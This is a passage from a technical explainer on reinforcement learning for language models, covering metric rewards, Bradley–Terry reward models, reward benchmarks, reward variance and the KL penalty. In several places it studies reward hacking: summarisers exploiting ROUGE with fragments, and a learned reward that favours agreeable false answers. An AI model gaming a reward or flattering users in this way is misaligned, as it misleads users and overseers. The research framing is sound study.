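The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of a motor-racing report scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the cross-entropy model's, yet it trailed off into "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." Such fragments can match a few more words, and ROUGE doesn't measure grammar. The researchers also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but those summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

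Training on a weighted sum of the two losses solved the problem. It lost more than half of the gain in ROUGE-L, but people rated its summaries above those from training on either loss alone. The cross-entropy term keeps the model close to human writing, while the reward pushes it to cover the article better. The penalty for drift later served much the same purpose in RLHF.

Reinforcement learning on a metric did not always hurt readability. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used REINFORCE to train sentence selection, and a separate step rewrote the selected sentences. Raters found the summaries more relevant and more readable than those of an earlier system. The two systems differed in other ways, so the result can't be credited to REINFORCE alone. Still, a policy that selects whole sentences has few chances to produce stray fragments.

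### The peakiness dispute

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned even the first claim. They trained a German–English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

Their explanation was that training makes the token probabilities "peakier", concentrating them on the tokens that were already most likely. This can happen even when every reply earns the same reward. Suppose every reply in the Australian example earns 1, with no baseline and a step size of 1. If the policy writes "It's", the update raises that token's probability from 0.40 to 0.55. If it writes "Unsure", that token's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.69. The average change in the logit is zero, but the probability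 of the more likely token after the update averages 0.63, up from 0.60.

In the translation system, the average entropy of the token probabilities fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training on BLEU. Choshen and colleagues pointed to earlier work in which sharpening a model's probabilities had by itself improved its scores. But this can't be the whole explanation, because sharpening every distribution equally doesn't change the text if the program always picks the most probable token. It can change the text when the program uses beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences and compares their total probabilities.

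Choshen and colleagues also simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens. The best token received a reward of 2, any others among the ten initially most likely received 1, and the rest received 0. After 100,000 updates, the best token had become the most likely only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth, its probability had hardly changed after a million updates. In the real system, when the correct token wasn't already the most likely, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps where the model is already nearly right.

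Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied with a wider set of experiments in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. All their systems learned from BLEU scores on German–English talks. Some had already trained on those talks, while others had trained on a different collection of texts and had to adapt. The table gives BLEU for greedy generation. Its last column shows the relative rise in the probability of the most likely token for the systems that had to adapt.

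| Training | BLEU, same talks | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.49 | 19.74 | – |
| Constant reward | 33.53 | 19.74 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 33.84 | 22.34 | 89% |
| BLEU reward with average baseline | 34.20 | 24.31 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.52 | 26.98 | 104% |
| Supervised training on the talks | – | 28.25 | 25% |

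(Minimum risk training is a relative of REINFORCE that samples several translations of a sentence and shifts probability among them.)

With a constant reward, the new-domain system became the peakiest and didn't improve. Its scores got worse during training with the original settings, and a smaller step size gave an average gain of only 0.09. Supervised training had the highest BLEU and the smallest rise in peakiness. A system that trained on its own translations, with no reward, also became much peakier without improving. So the reward mattered, at least when the system had something new to learn. On the familiar talks, every gain was about a point or less, which may be why Choshen and colleagues saw no difference between an informative reward and a constant one.

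Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model tries less likely tokens. On the familiar talks, a temperature of 1.2 made the system less peaky than the standard setting and left BLEU about the same. In the new domain, the lower and peakier setting of 0.8 scored 23.27 BLEU, against 21.26 at 1.2. The peakiness account fits this second result but can't explain why the constant reward failed.

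Next they counted how often the correct token moved up the model's ranking. Raising the temperature or subtracting a baseline moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks. Subtracting a baseline also added almost two BLEU points in the new domain, whereas Choshen and colleagues had found that subtracting a constant baseline stopped their system from learning. Wide beam searches, which often make translations worse, did less harm after reinforcement learning.

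The reply restores the first claim. It has no bearing on the second, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured every gain in BLEU.

### BLEU as a reward for modern models

By 2025 the starting models were far better, and Chang, Kim and colleagues tried BLEU again on general instructions in *BLEUBERI* (2025). They first checked how often BLEU scores matched users' choices between two chatbot replies. With five reference replies from strong language models, BLEU matched 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply. With a single reference from a very weak model, the match rate fell to 60.9%. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look quite different.

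They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks. They chose these prompts because the starting model's replies to them had low BLEU scores. A language model judged the results on four benchmarks, and the table gives the averages.

| Training | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
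| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

The random reward serves the same purpose as Choshen and colleagues' constant reward, and it improved results very little or made them worse. Training with BLEU worked nearly as well as training with the reward model on two of the three language models, but fell further behind on the smallest. In automatic fact-checking, the BLEU-trained model was also more accurate than the other two on two of three question sets, and matched the reward-model version on the third.

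The human evaluation provides weaker evidence. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote them. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second rater preferred the reward model's policy in 47.5% of cases and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model.

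So the earlier conclusion that training on BLEU spoils the text no longer holds in general. A modern model already writes fluently, and one pass over 5,000 prompts gives it little time to learn to exploit the metric. These results don't show whether longer training would bring back the fragments seen in 2017. The references also contain a good deal of human judgement, so BLEU rewarded resemblance to text that people had already shaped or approved. People wrote 45.2% of the references in the pool from which Chang and colleagues drew their prompts, and language models such as ChatGPT, which was itself trained with human feedback, wrote the rest.

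Automatic metrics are appealing partly because they are fast to compute. Chang and colleagues report that BLEU can score replies up to 48 times faster than their reward model. Filipek has since cut the time for a batch of 256 long texts from 764 to 19 milliseconds by moving the calculation to a graphics processor, though he reports no results from training a model with this faster version.

### From metrics to learned rewards

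BLEU needs a good reference for every training prompt, and it gives a low score to a good reply that is worded differently. A network trained on human ratings can avoid the second problem. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used such a network, BLEURT, as the reward for translation. For Japanese to English, the BLEURT score rose from 0.154 to 0.202, while BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75. BLEU also fell for German and Russian. Human raters found that translations from the models trained on BLEURT left out less of the meaning, but their ratings of overall adequacy were mixed.

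Ratings can also remove the need for references. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained a translation system on simulated ratings that were coarse, noisy and skewed, as real people's ratings are. The system still improved on standard metrics. Google's English–French system took 400,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 15 sampled translations per sentence, so even one sentence per step would have required six million ratings. People would have struggled to provide that many, but a network that has learned to predict their ratings can.

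## How human comparisons become a reward

A developer training a network to predict people's judgements first has to decide what to ask them. If people rate each reply from 1 to 10, one rater's 7 may be another's 4. But a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two replies is better. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people than scores in some of their tasks, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. Their contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of video clips.

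People can't judge every reply that reinforcement learning samples. In the main experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, a training run sampled a million summaries, about fifteen times the 64,832 comparisons in their whole dataset, which had already taken thousands of hours to label. If people rated the samples directly, every new run would also need new ratings, because each policy generates different text, whereas the human data for a reward model only has to be collected once.

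### The Bradley–Terry model

The link between comparisons and scores comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert starts from the idea that each item *i* has a hidden strength *pᵢ* above zero, and a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A network's output can be negative, so one writes the strength as *pᵢ* = e^(*rᵢ*), where the score *rᵢ* can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(*rᵢ*) gives

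$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where σ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In the Australian example, the learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2 make these predictions:

| Comparison | Score gap | Share of raters who choose the first |
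|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra" against "Unsure" | 1 | 73% |
| "It's Sydney" against "It's Canberra" | 1 | 73% |
| "It's Sydney" against "Unsure" | 2 | 88% |

Training works in the other direction, from choices to scores. Let *y_w* be the reply a rater preferred and *y_l* the one they rejected. The probability of all the recorded choices is the product of σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)) over the dataset *D*. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging turns this product into a loss:

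$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x, y_w, y_l) \in D} \log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\right),$$

where φ stands for the reward model's parameters. This is the cross-entropy loss of next-token training with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. The comparisons already exist and every step is smooth, so ordinary backpropagation can minimise it.

Suppose 100 raters compare "It's Canberra" with "Unsure", and the current gap between their rewards is 1 in favor of "It's Canberra". Each vote for "It's Canberra" adds 0.31 to the total loss, and each vote against it adds 1.31. The slope of the loss gives each vote for it a weight of 0.27 (1 minus 0.73) toward widening the gap, and each vote against it a weight of 0.73 toward narrowing the gap. With 73 votes for and 27 against, these effects cancel. The best gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds, log(73/27), which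 is very close to 1.

If all 100 raters chose "It's Canberra", the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two replies' scores grew, so training would keep widening it. Most pairs in a real dataset get a single vote, so nearly every pair would have this problem if each reply had its own separately adjustable score. A network limits this problem because the same parameters score many similar replies, some of which won their comparisons and some of which lost.

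### Scores without a zero point

Comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. If the three replies scored 5, 6 and 7 instead of 0, 1 and 2, every predicted percentage would be the same. When raters only compare replies to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because any function *c*(*x*) of the prompt cancels:

$$\left(r(x, y_w) + c(x)\right) - \left(r(x, y_l) + c(x)\right) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l).$$

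The raters' choices determine the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling the scores to 0, 2 and 4 would raise the predictions to 88% and 98%, which would no longer fit those choices.

A score of 1 can therefore mean different quality on different prompts. Developers usually shift the whole scale for convenience. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of human-written reference summaries to zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations, but a single shift for all prompts doesn't remove the constant specific to each prompt. Like a baseline that depends only on the prompt, these constants don't affect the average policy gradient. They can add noise if the algorithm subtracts one running average for all prompts. RLOO and GRPO compare replies to the same prompt, so the constant cancels exactly.

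*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that raters could also compare replies to different prompts. Such comparisons would fix the constants relative to one another, although raters may find it odd to compare, for example, a recipe with a poem.

### The reward network and its data

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model by adding an output layer with random weights to the fine-tuned summarisation model. Those starting weights and the order of the data affected the result enough that they trained 3 to 10 versions and kept the best. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

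For the summaries, labellers first passed a paid training stage. Before comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each seemed to mean without having read the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. Discarding the less confident answers made the reward model less accurate, and dropping the labellers who agreed least with the others didn't help.

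In a ranking of nine replies, each reply appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They instead put all the pairs from one ranking into the same training step, where the network scores each reply once and reuses that score in every pair that includes the reply.

Stiennon and colleagues tested reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the network size raised it by only about 1.8. The researchers also had labellers improve summaries with small edits. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the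 summary shorter, these figures were 62.6% and 76.4%, so the reward model favoured length more than people did.

### How often raters agree

Two people who compare the same pair of replies agree roughly three times out of four. A random choice would give 50%.

| Who compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Summaries: labellers with researchers | 77% |
| Summaries: researchers with each other | 73% |
| Summaries: labellers with each other | 72% |
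| Instructions: labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| Instructions: labellers who supplied none | 77.3% |

The first two figures come from comparisons between summaries by one small supervised model. Across all the summary data, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. When researchers discussed a pair first, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from missed details or haste, though the researchers also shared an idea of what a good summary is.

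A reward model's accuracy can exceed these rates. Suppose every pair were equally hard and each rater independently chose the more popular reply with probability *p*. Two raters would then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 73% when *p* is 0.84. A reward model that always identified the more popular reply would match a single rater 84% of the time. Real data are consistent with this, as taking the majority choice of three labellers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one label for most pairs so that they could cover more pairs.

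Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model predicts the preferences of the labellers it was trained on better than those of other labellers. They split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out. The drop is small, but the same company had hired all five groups to follow the same instructions.

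### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

Sun and colleagues list the conditions for raters' choices to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Each reply has a fixed underlying score. Each rater adds a personal error to each score and picks the reply with the higher total. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, independently for each comparison.

The errors have this property if they are the same Gumbel noise that Gumbel-softmax uses to draw a token. Say a rater's error is 2.25 for "It's Canberra" and −0.19 for "It's Sydney". Adding the errors to the scores gives 3.25 and 1.81, so this rater picks "It's Canberra" although its score is lower. Normally distributed errors would give Thurstone's older formula, which has a similar curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a more general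 probabilistic model.

A fixed score has consequences that a developer can test. If 73% of raters prefer "It's Canberra" to "Unsure" and 73% prefer "It's Sydney" to "It's Canberra", the formula requires that 88% prefer "It's Sydney" to "Unsure". Real raters might split evenly on that last pair, for example because they value different things, and then no set of three scores would fit. (How to combine people who disagree is partly a moral question.)

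The formula also implies that the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap grows, but a tired rater can press the wrong button on any pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Then the predicted probability for a gap of 2 is 84% instead of 88%, and no gap can raise it above 95%.

Errors average out only if they are independent. If most raters tend to favour replies that agree with the user, collecting more comparisons will make the score reflect that tendency more precisely. This is why "It's Sydney" has the highest reward in the example.

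Finally, the comparisons have to cover the text that the reward model will later score. Sun and colleagues contrast RLHF with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranked just 130 chatbots using 1.7 million comparisons by users. A typical RLHF dataset has half as many comparisons as replies, so each reply appears once, and the reward model has to infer its score from similar replies. Sun and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including a smooth enough true reward, a neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. However, this guarantee applies on average to pairs like those in the dataset, while reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes.

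### Results on summaries and instructions

The full method first gave a large improvement on the Reddit summaries in 2020. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times larger 43% of the time. Part of this success came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model's summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time. In a separate rating on a seven-point scale, labellers gave the top mark to 45% of that model's summaries, compared with 20% of the supervised model's and 23% of the authors'.

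The policy also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its training had included none. The learned reward was also a better target than ROUGE. When Stiennon and colleagues sampled many summaries and kept the highest-scoring one, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with the reward model.

Some of the gain over supervised training may come from better human data rather than from the use of comparisons. The supervised models imitated ordinary Reddit users, while the models trained on comparisons benefited from thousands of hours of paid, closely monitored work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations.

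In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers chose InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. The test prompts came from OpenAI customers whose data had not been used in training, and labellers who had supplied no training data showed similar preferences.

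These figures combine the effects of demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model better isolates the effect of the later stages, and InstructGPT won 73.4% of those comparisons. In tasks where the reply should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it showed no clear improvement on two tests of social bias.

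### Testing a reward model

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the better reply a higher score. RewardBench, the first widely used public test, has 2,985 prompts, each with one good and one bad reply. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes the prompts as covering general chat, harder conversations, reasoning and safety. Leading models soon scored so high that the test hardly separated them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists eleven models with averages between 86.7 and 93.6.

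*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by offering four replies, usually one good and three bad, so random guessing is right about 25% of the time. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real users and had not appeared in other tests. The table shows three of the models tested: two dedicated reward models and a general language model (Gemini) acting as a judge.

| Subset | Skywork V2, 8 billion | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork V1, 8 billion |
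|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 69.9 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 42.5 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 62.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 96.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 74.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 73.1 |

Skywork V2 had the highest average in the paper. Skywork V1 scored 73.1, 20 points below its 93.1 on the original RewardBench. The "focus" subset tests whether a reply stays on topic. "Ties" uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on "Ties" if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones.

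RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small errors of content and avoids favoring text for its attractive style. RMB tests reward models across 49 practical scenarios. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) argues that most such tests assume general standards of quality and leave out what a particular user wants.

A reward model with higher accuracy on such tests doesn't always produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the results of training. RewardBench 2 tracks later performance better, but Malik and colleagues warn against simply choosing the highest-scoring model. In their experiments, policies could become much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy.

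### Accuracy and reward variance

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, and Sun and colleagues argue that this order is all it needs to get right. Order is enough when a developer samples several replies and keeps the best one, but a policy gradient also uses the size of the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a policy can learn almost nothing from a reward model that ranks every reply correctly.

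Their measure is reward variance, the average squared distance between a reply's reward and the policy's expected reward:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y')]\right)^2\right].$$

Reward variance measures the spread of the rewards themselves and is separate from the variance of the gradient estimates, which a baseline reduces. In the Australian example, the reward variance is 0.60 × 0.42² + 0.38 × 0.58² + 0.02 × 1.58² = 0.28.

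Suppose a reward model uses most of its range to mark down gibberish, which the policy never writes, and gives the three replies 1.98, 1.99 and 2.00. The ranking hasn't changed, but the gaps are a hundred times smaller. The gradient for "It's" falls from 0.252 to 0.0025, so training needs roughly a hundred times as many steps for the same progress. GRPO would avoid this slowdown because it removes the scale of the rewards.

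Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time about tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while a very inaccurate one can work quickly, for instance by scoring one good reply far above all others. Finally, they prove that the best reward model depends on the policy, since a large score gap between two replies is useless if the policy hardly ever produces one of them. The last two proofs assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for each reply.

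Their experiments used ordinary language models and sampled gradients. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, played the part of the human raters. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on its choices, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy's own replies. They made a sixth by taking ArmoRM's scores and shrinking the gaps without changing the order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured the following:

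| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then used each one to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and judged the results by ArmoRM's original scores. The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. An average of variance and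 accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The negative correlation may not hold in general, because it comes from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. They also found that accuracy matters more as training continues, since an inaccurate reward eventually stops improving the policy and can make it worse. In a second experiment, with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most but didn't produce the best policies, because the model was inaccurate. A developer should check a reward model's accuracy and variance on replies from the policy they intend to train.

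### AI feedback, rubrics and verifiable rewards

The reward in a policy gradient can also come from AI feedback, rubrics, or automatic checks. In AI feedback, a language model compares the replies in place of a person, and the reward model learns from the language model's choices with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, used AI comparisons based on written principles to make a model less harmful, and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. A rubric lists criteria for a good reply. A judge, usually a language model, decides which criteria the reply meets, and a program adds up the points. For a verifiable reward, a program replaces the judge and checks the reply against a known answer or runs a test.

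The made-up scores below show how their source changes what the model in the Australia example learns. The AI judge here detects false statements. The rubric gives one point for naming the capital and one for making no false statements.

| Source of the reward | "Unsure" | "It's Canberra" | "It's Sydney" | Gradient for "It's" | Gradient for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.252 | 0.019 |
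| AI comparisons | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.444 | −0.057 |
| Rubric | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.216 | −0.038 |
| Verifiable reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.228 | −0.019 |

The algorithm is the same in each row, and all four rewards make the model answer more often. Only the human comparisons make the false answer more likely, because the invented raters liked agreement. An AI judge trained on such raters' choices could easily learn the same preference. The verifiable reward gives "Unsure" and "It's Sydney" the same score, so it doesn't discourage a wrong guess any more than an admission of doubt. The rubric scores them differently, but only because somebody wrote that distinction into it.

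Each source works better for some tasks than for others. The precise-instruction subset of RewardBench 2 includes requests such as answering without the letter "u". A short program can check this perfectly, and Malik and colleagues used such programs to label the data. Their best reward model still chose correctly only 66.3% of the time. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as a judge without a rubric. The model scored 80.4% on the original RewardBench but only 26.7%, barely above chance, on part of the precise-instruction subset.

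No program can check the quality of a long research report. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) notes that expert judgements would cost too much at the scale training requires. Most tests of such reports therefore use language models as judges, and it is still unclear how well current reward models can judge them.

Published training recipes combine several sources of feedback. For Tülu 3, language models made most of the judgements behind the preference pairs, and a later stage used verifiable rewards for mathematics and precise instructions. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with rewards that a program computed from fixed rules. In a later stage, it kept these rewards for reasoning tasks and used reward models for general requests, where fixed rules cannot check helpfulness and harmlessness.

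When two sources score the same reply, the developer also has to choose their relative weight. Suppose the Australian model receives its learned reward plus *w* points for a correct answer. "It's Canberra" then scores 1 + *w* and "It's Sydney" still scores 2. The gradient for "Sydney" becomes 0.019 × (1 − *w*), so the false answer becomes more likely if *w* is below 1 and less likely if it is above 1. The developer can't get *w* from the comparisons, because the size of a Bradley–Terry gap reflects how consistently raters preferred one reply, not how much a correct answer should count.

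## The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Whatever the source of the reward, RLHF normally subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. The developer has to choose the weight of this penalty too. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy has an exact formula, which researchers have used to learn from human preferences without reinforcement learning.

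### The divergence and the objective

For a prompt *x*, the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where π_ref is the starting model. Each logarithm measures how much more probable a reply has become, and the sum averages these logarithms over the replies the policy now writes. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

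Suppose training changes the probabilities of "Unsure", "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney" from 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 to 0.337, 0.580 and 0.083. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are −0.58, 0.42 and 1.42, and their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.17.

RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

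The weight β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. In the example, the expected reward rises by 0.33, from 0.42 to 0.75. At β = 1 the penalty is only 0.17, so the change is worth making.

The order of the two models in the divergence matters. A policy that stopped writing "Unsure" but kept the relative probabilities of its other replies would have a divergence of log(1/0.40) = 0.92. Averaging over the starting model's replies instead would make the divergence infinite. The penalty is therefore large for writing text that the starting model rarely writes, and fairly small for dropping text that it often writes.

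### Reasons for the penalty

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. If it was trained only on sensible answers, its scores for strings of random tokens are unreliable, and a policy trained without the penalty will find strings that it scores too highly. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since a policy that only maximises reward tends to give the same high-scoring answer every time.

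A third reason for the penalty is to keep the text fluent. It discourages fragments like those in the 2017 summaries trained on ROUGE, and it needs no reference texts, unlike the cross-entropy term that repaired those summaries. If the starting model writes a fragment once in a million replies and the policy writes it once in ten, each use lowers the reward by 11.5β.

### The best policy under the penalty

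The best policy follows from rearranging the objective. For each reply, multiply its starting probability by exp(*r*/β), then divide by the total *Z* so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives *r* = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes π_ref cancel:

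$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})
&= \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] \\
&= \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

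At β = 1 in the example, the three products are 0.60, 0.38 × 2.72 = 1.03 and 0.02 × 7.39 = 0.15. Dividing each by their total, 1.78, gives the second row of the table.

| β | "Unsure" | "It's Canberra" | "It's Sydney" | Expected reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.083 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.624 | 0.243 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
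| 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.256 | 0.736 | 1.73 | 2.52 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.91 |

The formula changes the odds between two replies by a factor that, for a given β, depends only on the gap between their rewards. "It's Canberra" starts out 19 times as probable as "It's Sydney". If the reward for "It's Sydney" is higher by 1, the formula multiplies the odds in its favour by e^(1/β), so the false answer becomes more probable than the true one once β falls below 0.34. Two replies with the same reward keep their original odds, however small β becomes.

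A reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models give every token some probability, so in practice such replies are very rare rather than impossible. At β = 0.1, a reward 2.07 points higher than another reply's multiplies the odds relative to that reply by a billion, but training would almost never sample a reply that rare. The formula also gives the optimum for each prompt separately. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* specifies that the formula assumes a free choice among all possible policies, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt and may not be able to match the optimum.

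### Stopping early

A developer can also limit the divergence by stopping training once the divergence reaches a set value. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit penalty makes little difference compared with stopping early. It cites experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which the penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but not the true reward.

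The Australian example shows how this can happen. Taking ten steps along the exact policy gradient without a penalty gives a divergence of 0.45. The optimum with the same divergence has a β of about 0.63.

| Policy with a divergence of 0.45 | Expected reward | "It's Canberra" | "It's Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps without a penalty | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Optimum with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

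The penalised optimum earns more learned reward than the early-stopped policy because it gives the rare, top-scoring reply a higher probability. The early-stopped policy has hardly begun to learn that reply, which is false in this example. This is one invented case, and the comparison would favour the penalty if the rare reply were the true one.

### The optimum as Bayesian updating

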